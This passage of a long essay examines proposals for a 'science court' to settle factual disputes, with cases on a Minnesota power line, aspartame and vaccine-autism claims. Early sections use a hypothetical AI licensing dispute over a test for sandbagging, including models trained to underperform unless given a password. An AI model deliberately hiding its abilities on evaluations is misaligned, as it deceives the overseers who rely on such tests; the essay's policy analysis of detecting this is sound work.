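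The court's report would not be binding. In Martin's example, the court might say whether saccharin, an artificial sweetener, causes cancer in people, to what degree and under what circumstances. It would not recommend that the government ban saccharin or allow its sale. Kantrowitz (1977) wrote in *Science Court Experiment* that the purpose was to let non-scientists make informed decisions.

Field thinks the science court would have resembled an arbitration panel more than a court, since it had a referee and assembled its judges for each case. He also thinks it would have been more useful for making general rules than for judging a particular plant or product.

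### An illustration with an AI test

In a hypothetical case, an AGI authority plans to license AI models only if they pass a test for "sandbagging," or deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. A developer says the test reliably catches models that hide their abilities. Outside researchers reply that no test can prove a model is not hiding abilities. The referee would send both statements back, because "reliably" has no agreed meaning and the researchers' objection applies to every possible test.

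The two sides then turn to an experiment in which engineers trained 100 copies of a model to answer biology questions badly unless the question contained a password. The engineers ran the test on those copies and on 100 ordinary ones. The judges might be statisticians, computer security specialists and psychologists who study how people fake poor results.

| Statement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
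| The test flagged 95 of the 100 copies trained to hide their ability, and 4 of the 100 ordinary copies. | Both sides accept it, and the court publishes it as agreed. |
| The test would do as well on copies trained to hide a different skill, such as writing malicious software. | One side challenges it, and the judges give an opinion after the hearing. |
| The test would do as well on a model that had learned to hide its abilities without anyone training it to. | One side challenges it, and the judges may well find too little evidence and suggest experiments. |
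| Missing five such models in 100 is acceptable. | The court leaves it to the authority or to Congress. |
| The authority should refuse licenses until someone has done the missing experiments. | The court leaves it to the authority or to Congress. |

The third statement matters most, because the authority wants to catch models that nobody has deliberately altered. A finding of "not known" would stop the developer from presenting the 95 percent figure as if it applied to those models, though it would not settle whether to grant a license.

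Martin warned that scientists often fill a gap in the evidence with an assumption, such as a guessed value in a mathematical model, and then report a single answer. He regarded making such an assumption as a policy choice about how to act in ignorance, and wanted any fact-finding body to identify each assumption and explain how it affected the certainty of the result. In the AI case, an overall estimate of risk might rest on the assumption that the test catches natural sandbagging as often as the trained kind. The judges would have to show how much the estimate depended on that assumption.

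### Whether facts can be separated from values

Critics began objecting before the task force presented its plan to about 250 people at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. Their most common objection was that nobody can cleanly separate scientific facts from political and moral values. In *Can a Science Court Settle Controversies Between Scientists?*, Garfield (1989) quotes the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, who thought that separation might work for simple measurements that need little interpretation. But she added that people seldom fight over those, or that existing procedures handle the disputes well enough. The hard disputes are usually about probabilities, and Garfield thought values were likely to influence how scientists discussed them.

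Mazur called this objection a "red herring." He accepted that all human knowledge involves some evaluation, but he only wanted to remove the obvious policy preferences that lead people on opposite sides to report different facts. A value that both sides share, or that is too subtle to affect the decision, can harmlessly stay in the statement. His example was Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump. One can ask whether the chemicals made residents ill without saying what the government owes them. He reported that in several small trials at universities, separating the two kinds of question had never been a serious problem.

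Field adds that American law depends on a similar distinction every day, because juries decide facts. The comparison is only partly convincing, since juries also decide whether a driver was careless, which depends on how people ought to behave as well as on what happened.

Mazur is right that most disputes contain many factual questions that a referee could isolate. The difficulty is deciding what to measure. In the delta smelt case, a science court could have explained to Judge Wanger how raw and corrected fish counts differed, but it could not have told him which the agency should use. Similarly, in the AI example, if a model scores slightly lower when it detects a test, someone has to decide how large the drop must be before it counts as hiding an ability.

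Cranor (1993), in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, concluded that a science court's potential to help regulate substances that cause cancer was "not high." Kantrowitz (1995), in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, blamed much modern pessimism on people's failure to distinguish what is from what ought to be. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who supports a different kind of science court, said in an Undark interview, *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), that science makes sense only in the context of its use. She also found Kantrowitz's version elitist.

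### Who chooses the question

The physicist Barry Casper made a sharper version of the objection. Even if judges could answer a factual question neutrally, someone has to choose the question, and he thought that choice usually involves political values. A court that asks how many people a reactor accident would kill, for example, leaves out whether the country could use less electricity. According to Jurs, Casper also thought it undesirable to separate the facts from the other considerations, because the facts become important only alongside them.

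The procedure partly addressed this problem by having each case manager submit statements. Neither side would control the list, and a critic of the reactor could submit statements about saving energy. But the case managers could work only within the issue the court had chosen, and only groups the court had selected could submit anything. In the AI example, the developer and the researchers might argue for months about the sandbagging test while nobody asked whether a different way of training the model would make sandbagging less likely. No procedure can entirely prevent this. A judge who appoints a Rule 706 expert also chooses the question, as Judge Pointer did for the breast implant panel, but the lawsuit usually determines which facts matter.

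### Whether scientists should argue like lawyers

Other critics disliked the courtroom model itself. Nelkin thought a contest rewards winning more than finding the truth. Abraham Sofaer, a law professor, called adversarial procedure "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding scientific truth because its main aim is fairness.

It can also be very slow. Field, who supports the idea, retells a well-known story about a federal hearing on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5 or 90 percent peanuts. The hearing lasted more than ten years and produced over 7,700 pages of transcript. He suspects most scientists would dread cross-examination and doubts that a witness's manner reveals much about which scientific claim is correct.

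Martin replied that the worst features of trials are not essential and that a new institution could leave them out. A referee could stop an advocate from badgering a witness, for instance. He thought cross-examination worth keeping because it makes opponents address the same points. Without it, he complained, one often reads two learned discussions that reach opposite results without answering each other's arguments. He also pointed out that scientists can wait indefinitely for a correct answer, while officials have deadlines and sometimes need a decision more than they need the right one.

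This is a good argument for making the two sides answer each other, but a weaker one for holding a trial, because a written exchange would serve the same purpose. It also depends on the judges being able to tell which answer is better, which researchers have since tested in experiments on adversarial argument.

Critics also had doubts about the judges. Richard Talbott, a lawyer with a doctorate in physiology, noticed that anyone who knows a subject well enough to judge it has probably already formed a view. The task force proposed using scientists from neighboring fields. They would be less biased but also less expert, and the case managers would have to explain a good deal to them.

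### The authority of a verdict

The angriest critics thought a science court would be dangerous. The biologist Barry Commoner called it an attempt to "reintroduce authoritarianism in science." At Leesburg, critics asked how a little-known researcher could challenge the rulings of a supreme court of science. Nelkin expected the public to remember a finding and forget its qualifications. Jurs also reports that some feared scientists with minority views would lose their funding.

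The task force had anticipated some of this. It wrote in its report that it had "no illusions" that the procedure would arrive at the truth, which tends to change from year to year. It presented the court as a protection against scientists who impose their values on others, and borrowed Pascal's definition of tyranny as the extension of authority beyond competence. According to *Proposed Science Court*, a summary in a Justice Department library, each finding would be valid only until new evidence arose. Kantrowitz also thought that any scientist who tells the public or officials about facts that bear on policy should be ready to answer expert opponents in public. Well-connected advisors who had previously given their advice in private would then be the most exposed to challenge.

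These replies do not resolve a dilemma that Garfield identified. If people treat the court's findings as authoritative, the findings may shape the political debate far more than Kantrowitz intended, but if people ignore them, the court is just another advisory panel and the losing side will carry on as before. The first danger seems real, since the breast implant panel's report influenced settlements even though it bound nobody.

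Mazur eventually proposed to drop the judges. In the small trials he knew of, the experts had disagreed much less than anyone expected, and nobody could resolve the few remaining disputes with the existing data. A panel of judges would have had to answer "not known" each time. He preferred mediation, in which a referee helps the two sides write down what they agree and disagree about. Mediation would answer the charge of authoritarianism, but Field was not sure it would work. A side that benefits from the status quo has little reason to negotiate unless it could lose, and a third party that could announce that its evidence is inadequate might give it a reason. In the AI example, a developer that already had its license would have no obvious reason to admit that nobody knew how well the test worked on unaltered models.

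### Martin's qualified defense

James Martin, a law professor at the University of Michigan, was one of the more careful supporters. In *The Proposed "Science Court"*, Martin (1977) preferred Kantrowitz's model to the alternatives, suggested refinements and followed an imaginary case through it, but ended by asking whether a science court was worth the trouble. Two years later he still thought the idea plausible enough to test, but he had come to suspect that it was too grand for all but a few problems of great national importance.

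He now wanted existing agencies to adopt the procedure. A temporary task force would write general guidelines, and a permanent group would help each agency adapt them to its own work and budget. In every version, opponents would have to answer each other directly, someone neutral would preside, and the findings would state any uncertainty and measure it where possible. Martin expected officials to accept this more readily than a new institution that reduced their power.

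Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, also favored procedures designed for the kind of science regulators use, although she was much more critical of the science court than Martin was. Martin's version would also help a judge reviewing an agency, a use neither of them was writing about. If the agency held the exchange before it decided, the lists of agreed and disputed facts would be part of the administrative record, like the findings of Yellin's two planning groups. The judge could then check whether the agency had dealt with each fact that its own experts had left in dispute.

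## What happened when versions of a science court were tried

Kantrowitz wanted a full-scale trial of his procedure, and for a few months he seemed likely to get one. By January 1977, 28 leading scientific organizations had endorsed the experiment, according to Jurs. That month Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president. Mazur recalls that the new White House had other priorities, though it was not hostile to the science court, and the federal plan faded. Looser versions of the idea still reached a governor, a federal regulator and a specialized tribunal.

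### The Minnesota power line

In 1973 two electric cooperatives announced a high-voltage line from a coal-burning plant in North Dakota to Delano, Minnesota. Federal agencies would not let it follow the interstate highways because they thought it would be unsightly there, and state agencies kept it out of wildlife areas. The cooperatives therefore routed it diagonally across farmers' fields, and a dispute followed, according to Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*.

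The farmers persuaded county officials to refuse zoning approval, but a new law gave the state the final say over routes. A state agency then held hearings, rejected the claim that the line would harm people's health, and let construction go ahead. The state Supreme Court upheld the decision, as MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020) recounts. Protesters blocked surveyors and damaged equipment, and county sheriffs said they could not keep order.

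Rudy Perpich became governor in December 1976. Barely a week later he slipped away from his staff and drove from farm to farm in an unmarked car, according to Minnesota Public Radio's *The 'people's governor' steps in*. His aides decided that the dispute was about payment for the land, whether the cooperatives had chosen the route legally, and health and safety. They thought the courts and the legislature could deal with the first two. In March 1977 Perpich proposed a science court for the health and safety questions, and the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to pay for it.

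The farmers did not like the terms. Alice Tripp, one of the protesters, writes in *Farmers Topple Towers* (1980) that the court would have had no legal power. The farmers would have had to stop protesting while it worked, but construction would have continued, and the line would have been up before the court reported. The farmers agreed to take part if the cooperatives stopped building during the proceedings.

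They also wanted the court to consider whether the line was needed, whether it could go somewhere else, and whether the cooperatives should be able to take private land for it. They wanted Perpich as the judge, not a panel of scientists. In the spring of 1978, more than 6,500 people gathered to demand a halt to construction and an inquiry into the need for the line, according to the magazine Rain. The cooperatives insisted that the court consider only health and safety, and they would not stop work. Perpich refused to widen the inquiry or serve as its judge, and the science court never met.

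Barry Casper, the physicist who had objected that choosing the question is itself a political act, taught at a college in Minnesota. He and a colleague, the political scientist Paul Wellstone, interviewed the protesters and concluded that health had never been their main concern. The farmers talked about it partly because official procedures, such as environmental impact statements, gave them few other ways to object. They cared most about losing control of their land to meet a social need that they doubted existed. Perpich's aide Ronnie Brooks disagreed, and told Physics Today that health and safety were "by far, the major issues voiced."

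Casper was not a neutral observer, since he later ran for lieutenant governor on a ticket with Tripp that won 20 percent of the vote against Perpich in the Democratic primary. But the farmers' terms support his account, because none of the topics they asked to add was about health. Both accounts could be true, since people often voice the objection that officials are prepared to hear.

A science court would probably have struggled to answer even the question Perpich gave it. According to Tripp, the state health department could not assure people that the line was safe, but said too little was known about the hazards to stop construction. Like Mazur's small trials, the court would very likely have ended with questions that nobody had the data to answer, and someone would still have had to decide whether to build in the meantime.

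Perpich sent state troopers instead. Tripp reports 150 troopers and 100 arrests in the winter of 1978. By the time she wrote, protesters had toppled thirteen towers, but the line was operating.

Kantrowitz did not accept that his idea had failed in Minnesota, since it had never been used there. He blamed the governor's lack of power to make people take part. Mazur noticed that whenever someone proposed a procedure like the science court, the side losing the political fight wanted to join and the winning side had to be pushed, which suggests why such power matters. The cooperatives already had their permits and had little to gain from a hearing.

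Kantrowitz contrasted Minnesota with a spring 1977 review of nuclear fusion research. Federal energy officials had to compare eleven unconventional designs for a fusion reactor and thought ordinary peer review would take too long. Instead, advocates for each design, usually people who had helped develop it, defended it against appointed critics. A panel of physicists, reactor specialists and an electricity industry representative scored each design on its physics, its technology and how desirable the finished reactor would be.

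James Decker, who chaired the committee that organized the review, was generally pleased with it. He complained that some critics had not taken the job seriously, but found that the participants behaved more like scientists than lawyers. Several critics changed sides when an advocate produced convincing evidence. The officials could impose this procedure because they controlled research money that the advocates wanted. It is much easier to use such a procedure when an agency is deciding how to spend its own budget than when people are fighting over somebody's farm.

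### The aspartame board

The FDA went further than Minnesota and held a hearing before a panel of scientists, called a Public Board of Inquiry.

In 1974 the FDA approved the sweetener aspartame for use in dry foods. John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied how certain amino acids damage animals' brains, objected. So did James Turner, a lawyer who represented a consumer group. They were entitled to a formal hearing before an administrative law judge but gave it up in exchange for a hearing before a board of three scientists from outside the agency, the first such board the FDA had used.

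The board took more than five years to meet. An FDA task force had found problems in the laboratory records of the manufacturer, G.D. Searle, and the agency suspended its approval while auditors checked 15 studies. The auditors found discrepancies but judged the studies authentic.

GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how the FDA chose the board. Its food bureau, the objectors and Searle each nominated five people, and the acting commissioner picked one from each list. Walle Nauta, a brain anatomist from the bureau's list, chaired the board. The objectors had nominated Peter Lampert, a pathologist, and Searle had nominated Vernon Young, a nutritional biochemist, so each side could expect at least one member to take its arguments seriously.

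The board had to decide whether aspartame posed a risk of brain damage, whether it might cause brain tumors in rats, and, given those answers, whether the FDA should allow it in food. The last is a policy question, which Kantrowitz would never have put to a panel of scientists. Olney raised the tumor question because he had found in the FDA's files that 12 of 320 rats fed aspartame in one study had developed brain tumors. The food bureau thought he was wrong, but the commissioner at the time put the question on the agenda.

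The hearing ran from January 30 to February 1, 1980. Turner wanted the board to examine how carefully Searle had run its experiments, and the objectors showed the members a photograph of animal feed containing large lumps of a test chemical that the rats might have avoided eating. The board declined because it saw its job as interpreting the data, and the auditors had already dealt with the studies' quality. The board also left out soft drinks, potentially the biggest use of aspartame, because Searle's application covered only dry foods. The FDA approved aspartame for soft drinks three years later.

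The board ruled in October 1980. It sided with Searle on brain damage, since nobody could plausibly eat enough aspartame to reach a toxic level. A healthy adult would have to swallow about 600 sweetener tablets in one sitting to reach even the cautious limit for pregnant women. But the board agreed with Olney about tumors and withdrew the FDA's approval pending more animal tests.

Much of the disagreement was about one two-year study, in which Searle had fed rats four different doses.

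| Dose of aspartame | Brain tumors found |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Lowest | 4 |
| Second-lowest | 1 |
| Second-highest | 5 |
| Highest | 2 |

The board combined the two lower doses and the two higher doses, which gave tumor rates of 3.1 and 4.3 percent. This made tumors appear to increase with the dose, a typical sign that a substance causes cancer, although they went up and down across the four separate doses. One tumor at the highest dose was of a kind that usually begins in the embryo, and the rat had died only eight weeks after it started eating aspartame. FDA staff thought aspartame had probably not caused this tumor. Excluding that rat, there were six tumors at the higher doses and five at the lower doses.

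The comparison with untreated rats was not conclusive either. The 120 untreated rats made up a little over a quarter of the animals but had only one of the 13 tumors. If aspartame had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 9 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of harm, but it gives little reassurance about a product that millions of people would eat.

The board's ruling was binding unless the FDA's commissioner overturned it. Arthur Hull Hayes, a pharmacologist, became commissioner in the spring of 1981, and a team of agency staff advised him. Three of the five advisers who reviewed the tumor question were not convinced that Searle had ruled out a risk. One of them, the statistician Satya Dubey, called the data "worrisome" in an internal memo, according to UPI (1987). Hayes approved aspartame in July, less than ten months after the board ruled.

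FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981) gives Hayes's reasons. The board had distrusted Searle's studies partly because the untreated rats had far more tumors than published research would predict. Hayes answered that the published studies with very low rates were flawed and had probably missed tumors. He preferred figures from the National Cancer Institute, which had used the same rat strain, supplier and laboratory as Searle. Tumors were found in 2.2 percent of the institute's untreated rats and about 2 percent of Searle's. He also thought that the apparent effect of the dose depended heavily on the one unusual tumor, and that the board had made factual errors about how early the tumors appeared.

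Hayes answered the board point by point, and his argument about the background rate is a good one. But he also drew support from a Japanese study that arrived after the board had ruled, and he acknowledged that the parties to the hearing had not had a chance to criticize it.

Hayes's decision looks more awkward in light of the legal standard. FDA rules define a safe additive as one for which there is "a reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that it does no harm, and the manufacturer has to prove it. All three board members were competent scientists, and presumably the three doubtful advisers were too. Hayes did not need unanimity, but he was deciding how much disagreement is compatible with "reasonable certainty," a question that experiments on rats could not settle.

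GAO investigated the approval at a senator's request. It concluded that the FDA had followed the required process and that Hayes had addressed the issues the board raised. It found no evidence that anyone had pressured him. GAO also said that it lacked the expertise to judge the science. A court reviewing Hayes's decision under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard would have been in much the same position.

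One official reversed the aspartame board's decision by writing a careful explanation, even though the board had more legal force than Kantrowitz ever wanted for his science court. Critics of the science court had feared that nobody would dare challenge its verdicts. The tests the board had asked for also lost their urgency. GAO reported in 1987 that scientists were studying aspartame's effects on seizures, headaches and several other problems, but not on brain tumors.

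The board might have had more influence if it had answered only the factual questions. Hayes would have found it hard to reject a finding that the rat studies did not settle the tumor question, because his own advisers were divided. But the board also ruled on whether aspartame should be sold, which gave him a decision he could overturn.

### The vaccine special masters

The special masters who decide vaccine-injury claims are lawyers, but they hear the same kind of medical dispute year after year.

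Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the vaccine business. A person who believes a vaccine injured them files a claim against the secretary of health and human services, and a tax on vaccines pays for any award. The judges of the Court of Federal Claims appoint up to eight special masters for four-year terms. There is no jury, and the formal rules of evidence do not apply. A special master can ask for evidence that neither side has offered and can question the experts directly.

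A published table lists injuries that the program presumes a vaccine caused if they appear within a set time. Anyone with a different injury has to show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. The program pays reasonable legal and expert fees even to people who lose, if they brought the claim in good faith and with a reasonable basis, so a family without money can still hire an expert.

By the early 2000s thousands of families were claiming that vaccines had caused their children's autism, which was not listed in the Vaccine Injury Table. In 2002 the court began handling these claims together, eventually about 5,000 of them. A committee of the families' lawyers put forward two theories. The first was that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism in combination with thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury that had been used in other vaccines. The second was that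 thimerosal alone caused it. Three special masters each heard one test case on each theory.

The special masters held hearings on the combined theory in 2007. They heard 28 experts and received more than 900 medical articles, and the transcripts ran to about 5,000 pages. One of the families' main pieces of evidence was a Dublin laboratory's report that it had found measles virus in the intestines of autistic children.

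Stephen Bustin, an expert on the laboratory's method, testified for the government. The measles virus's genetic material is RNA, which the test could detect only after a preliminary step converted it to DNA. The laboratory recorded positive results even when its staff skipped that step. The test must therefore have detected material that was already DNA, which could not have been measles virus and was likely contamination. The special masters found this persuasive.

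In the breast implant litigation, cross-examination exposed a conflict of interest but no decisive scientific mistake. The autism hearings are a better example of an adversarial procedure uncovering an error in the science. But uncovering it took an expert who had gone through the laboratory's notebooks, not just a lawyer asking hostile questions.

All three special masters rejected the combined theory in February 2009. George Hastings, who decided Michelle Cedillo's case, wrote that it was not a close one. Judges of the Court of Federal Claims upheld all three decisions that year, and in 2010 the Federal Circuit upheld the two that reached it. In March 2010 the special masters also rejected the theory about thimerosal alone. The three worked separately on different children's cases but shared most of the general scientific evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than agreement among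 three independent investigations would be.

The autism cases were also a fairly easy test of the special masters' judgment, because large studies in several countries had already found no link. We can learn more from them about the procedure. Test cases let the court examine the general science once and thoroughly, and the families' lawyers had chosen which theories to put forward. Families who disliked the result could still reject it and sue the manufacturer, although in 2011 the Supreme Court barred lawsuits over a vaccine's design.

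The health secretary, a political appointee, can still change what counts as a vaccine injury by adding conditions to the table by regulation, after consulting an advisory commission and taking public comments. In July 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had long promoted the claim that vaccines cause autism, called the program broken and said he would fix it. If a secretary added symptoms of autism to the table, families with new claims would no longer have to prove that a vaccine caused them, which earlier families had failed to do. The special masters would have to apply the new table even if they thought the science behind it was wrong.

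The power line, sweetener and vaccine cases all raised the practical questions of who defined the dispute and who made the final decision.

| | Minnesota power line | Aspartame board | Autism claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who framed the question | The governor's staff; the farmers wanted to add the need for the line | The FDA, after negotiating with the objectors | Congress set the legal test, and the families' lawyers chose the theories |
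| Force of the finding | None | Binding unless the commissioner overturned it | Binding unless a court overturned it or the family rejected it |
| Who could overrule it | The governor and the cooperatives could have ignored it | The commissioner, who weighed the evidence again himself | Judges, who had to defer on the facts |

The last row explains much of the difference between the aspartame board and the special masters. Both could issue binding decisions, but people without their specialized experience could overrule them. Hayes was free to reweigh the evidence on every tumor, whereas judges can set aside a special master's findings of fact only if they are arbitrary or capricious. A panel's influence therefore depends heavily on how closely the law allows a reviewer to re-examine its findings.

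People were also more willing to take part when they had helped frame the question. Olney got his question about tumors onto the agenda and attended the hearing, while the Minnesota farmers could not get theirs considered and stayed away.

### Judges with technical training

Some European courts have appointed scientists and engineers as judges. Germany's Federal Patent Court, which opened in Munich in 1961, decides whether patents are valid. Its technical judges have a degree in science or engineering, practical experience and knowledge of patent law, and many are former patent examiners. They have the same vote and job security as the legal judges. A panel hearing a challenge to a patent usually has three technical judges and two legal judges, so the technical judges can outvote the legal ones.

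The Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023 and now covers 18 countries of the European Union, also uses both kinds of judge. Its local panels consist of three lawyers, who can add a technical judge from a pool if a party asks or they think it would help. Many technical judges work part-time and otherwise practice as patent attorneys. This keeps their knowledge current, but a judge's firm may represent competitors of the companies before the court.

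Even in Germany, scientists do not make the final decision, because appeals go to the Federal Court of Justice, whose judges are all lawyers and may appoint their own expert.

Researchers cannot easily tell whether technical judges reach better decisions. They can measure how long cases take or how often an appeals court reverses them, but a reversal by lawyers does not prove that the engineers were wrong. For American evidence, Jurs relies on a 1989 study by Rochelle Dreyfuss of the Federal Circuit's first five years, which found that the court had made patent law more uniform and easier to apply. But sending every patent appeal to one court would tend to make the law more uniform whoever the judges were. The Federal Circuit's judges also do not need scientific training, as Jurs acknowledges, so its record is evidence for specialization and not for putting scientists on the bench.

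### Jurs's court of scientist-judges

The patent courts and America's specialized bankruptcy courts encouraged Jurs to propose a federal Court of Scientific Jurisdiction in 2010. Trial judges with backgrounds in science and engineering would hear the most complex cases. The court would sit in one place, probably Washington, so that a case about epidemiology could go to a judge who understood it or a related field. Appeals would go to the Federal Circuit.

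He thought the need had grown since *Daubert*, because few judges had the training to screen scientific testimony as that decision required. His court would concentrate on cases in which the science was new or likely to come up again in other courts, to keep its caseload manageable.

Jurs kept one of the most useful features of the 1976 plan, which was that each important ruling would separate the agreed facts, the disputed facts and the open questions. Other courts could follow the reasoning without treating the scientific findings as binding. Juries would remain, because the Constitution guarantees them in many civil cases, but they would hear only evidence that a scientifically trained judge had screened.

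This design avoids several of the objections to Kantrowitz's version. Nobody has to choose the advocates or persuade the winning side to attend, because a lawsuit already has parties, and a defendant who stays away loses. The complaint and the answer set out the dispute. A science court with these powers could have compelled the Minnesota cooperatives to appear. The farmers would still have needed a legal claim, though, and state judges had already ruled against them.

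The more serious difficulty is that the parties cannot cross-examine a judge about what she knows privately. If she rejects a study because of something she learned in graduate school, they may never find out that her information was twenty years old. Jurs writes that judges should not simply set aside their own expertise, and he counts it as an advantage that they could notice research neither side had mentioned. He would have judges rely more on existing rules that allow them to question witnesses and recognize established facts. Those rules would bring some of a judge's private knowledge into the open, but only when she realized she was using it.

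His court would not help much with agencies, because he leaves administrative cases outside its jurisdiction. A company challenging an AGI authority would still go before a generalist judge. The "Tech Court" that Neitz proposed in 2025 comes closer to helping with such challenges, although it resembles Jurs's specialized court more than Kantrowitz's public hearing on disputed facts.

### Pamuk's citizen jury

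Zeynep Pamuk proposed a version of the science court that kept the scientists as advocates but replaced the scientist-judges with a jury of randomly chosen citizens. Experts on two sides of a policy question would argue their case and cross-examine each other in public, and the jury would then recommend one of the two policies. Her example was a choice between strict and looser restrictions during the Covid-19 pandemic.

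She wanted to change how governments handle disagreement among their advisors. She told Undark that American health officials had all publicly advised against masks in early 2020, while scientists were still debating the evidence in private. When the officials reversed their advice that April, people found it hard to trust them.

Pamuk's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?* describes an example from 1976, the year of the science court task force. After a soldier died in a swine flu outbreak at Fort Dix, New Jersey, the director of the Center for Disease Control wanted to vaccinate the whole population. He polled his advisory committee by telephone to make sure nobody would object. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came, and the vaccine was found to be associated with a higher risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. A later review found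 that the scientists had been overconfident and that the committee had suppressed dissent for the sake of consensus.

A public hearing would have made it harder to hide those doubts. But a jury might not have decided any better, since the director would still have argued that waiting could cost lives, and the jurors could not have known that no pandemic would come.

Pamuk would let the jury weigh facts and values together, so nobody has to separate them in advance. This would have suited the Minnesota farmers much better than Perpich's plan, because a jury could have considered whether the state needed the line at all. Casper and Wellstone argued for a similarly broad forum at the time, and Kantrowitz replied that such a forum was fine as long as a science court handled only the factual part.

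But somebody still has to choose the question and reduce it to two options. A jury asked to pick between routes across farmland and through a wildlife area could not answer that the state should build neither. Pamuk also describes the jury's decision as one input into public debate, so it would have no more legal force than Perpich's court would have had. The farmers had asked for the governor as their judge, an elected official who could act on what he heard. A randomly chosen jury would have understood their complaint about the land, but it could not have stopped the construction.

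## Whether a non-expert can judge between experts

Pamuk's jurors would have to choose between two scientists who both know far more than they do. A judge who appoints a neutral expert has a similar problem. She needs the expert because she lacks the knowledge to assess the agency's scientists, and that also makes the expert hard to assess. Hans and Saks call the role of the expert witness a paradox in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* (2018). Technical advisors and special masters raise the same difficulty, and a science court would pass it on to whoever chose the scientist-judges.

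### Brewer's coin toss

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer argued in 1998 that non-experts often cannot choose rationally between experts. *Expertise on Trial* (Dillon, 2018) sets out his argument. Suppose a court tosses a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red or green. The verdict may be correct, but nobody would accept it as legitimate, because the coin had no connection to the light. Brewer thought a court choosing between scientists it doesn't understand may be doing something similar.

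He considered four ways a judge might choose between experts. She could evaluate the science herself, but she lacks the training. She could look for failures of ordinary logic, such as an expert who contradicts himself, but few experts make mistakes that a layperson would notice. She could go by demeanor, but lawyers pay well for witnesses who sound convincing, so a confident manner reveals little about whether the witness is right.

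That leaves credentials, but the judge needs someone to tell her which credentials matter, and a reason to trust that person. A more serious problem is that both sides can often find an expert with an impressive post. Brewer concluded that when the experts are sincere and about equally well credentialed, a non-expert choosing between them will do no better on average than by flipping a coin.

His conclusion is limited to experts with similar qualifications, since credentials still help a judge when one side's expert is plainly less qualified. But it would often apply in a major case against an agency, because both sides can usually afford good experts.

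When a judge reviewing an agency can't tell which expert is right, the agency normally wins, because arbitrary-and-capricious review requires her to uphold a reasonable choice. This is less arbitrary than tossing a coin, but she will probably miss any mistake that only another expert could see.

Brewer proposed giving "two hats" to one person, who would have both a judge's authority and scientific training, like the technical judges of Germany's patent court. Dillon objects that nobody can be an expert in every science that comes before a court. He proposes an office of "scientific adjuncts" within the federal courts, who would decide scientific questions before trial and testify at trial. The adjuncts would have more power than Trubatch's office would. Someone without their expertise might still have to hire them, but could do so carefully and in advance rather than during a lawsuit.

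### Five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman was a little more hopeful in *Experts* (2001), which lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, third parties' assessments of their expertise, their interests, and their track records. This list is hard to apply to frontier AI, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and they keep much of what they learn secret.

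A novice usually can't check the technical claims in an expert's argument, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman counted this as a sign of greater expertise, though not proof, and warned that quick, smooth answers may only show good coaching. Courts already rely on a similar test, as in the ethylene oxide case. The test should work for AI too, provided both experts have seen the same evidence. If only the developer's expert has access to the model, the opposing expert may leave objections unanswered because he had nothing to examine.

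Counting the experts on each side is riskier. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a hundred of them agreeing adds nothing to the guru's word. A second expert's agreement is useful only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when she is wrong. AI researchers are not slavish followers, but if they all rely on the same few tests, they may agree because the tests share a flaw.

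The law professor Edward Cheng would have courts ask what the relevant scientific community believes rather than what is true. Caudill, Collins and Evans, in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, also want judges to look for consensus, but they discuss how hard it is to find, since each side can hire experts to testify about what the consensus is. There might be no consensus about an unreleased AI model, because hardly anyone outside the company would have studied it.

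Credentials also reflect agreement among experts, because a university gives a degree to people who have mastered what its professors believe. In frontier AI, the most relevant credential is probably experience building or testing an advanced model. The companies that an AGI authority would regulate largely decide who gets that experience.

Evidence of bias is easier for a judge to use, because lawyers are good at finding payments and shareholdings. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded reports had unfavorable conclusions, against 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. But evidence of bias helps a judge choose between two experts only if one is less compromised than the other. In frontier AI, both may have worked for a developer or hope to. A bias shared by a whole field, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract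 funding, is even harder to detect.

Track records may be the best evidence of which expert to trust. In Goldman's example, only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day can check. AI researchers make many predictions that non-experts can check within months, such as whether the next model will pass a particular test or whether users will get around its safeguards.

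Predictions of disaster are much harder to score. If the authority refuses a license because an expert warns that a model could help design a pathogen, nobody finds out whether she was right. If it grants the license and two years pass safely, that hardly disproves a warning of a 1 percent risk. A judge also can't practically compile an expert's record during a case, so somebody would have to keep the records beforehand.

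Using the list also takes some expertise. A judge would need to know a fair amount about AI research to tell whether two evaluators had worked independently, or whether a successful prediction had been difficult to make.

### What judges understand

After *Daubert* required judges to screen scientific testimony, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues surveyed a random, nationally representative sample of 400 state judges about the decision's criteria (*Asking the gatekeepers*, 2001). These criteria include whether a test could prove a theory false (falsifiability) and how often a method gives wrong results (its error rate).

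The results Dillon reports are discouraging. Of the judges surveyed, 88 percent thought falsifiability was a useful guide, but only 6 percent clearly understood it, and 35 percent clearly did not. One judge wanted to know "if the evidence was falsified." For error rates, 91 percent thought the idea was useful, but 4 percent clearly understood it and 10 percent clearly did not. Most of the other answers were too vague to classify.

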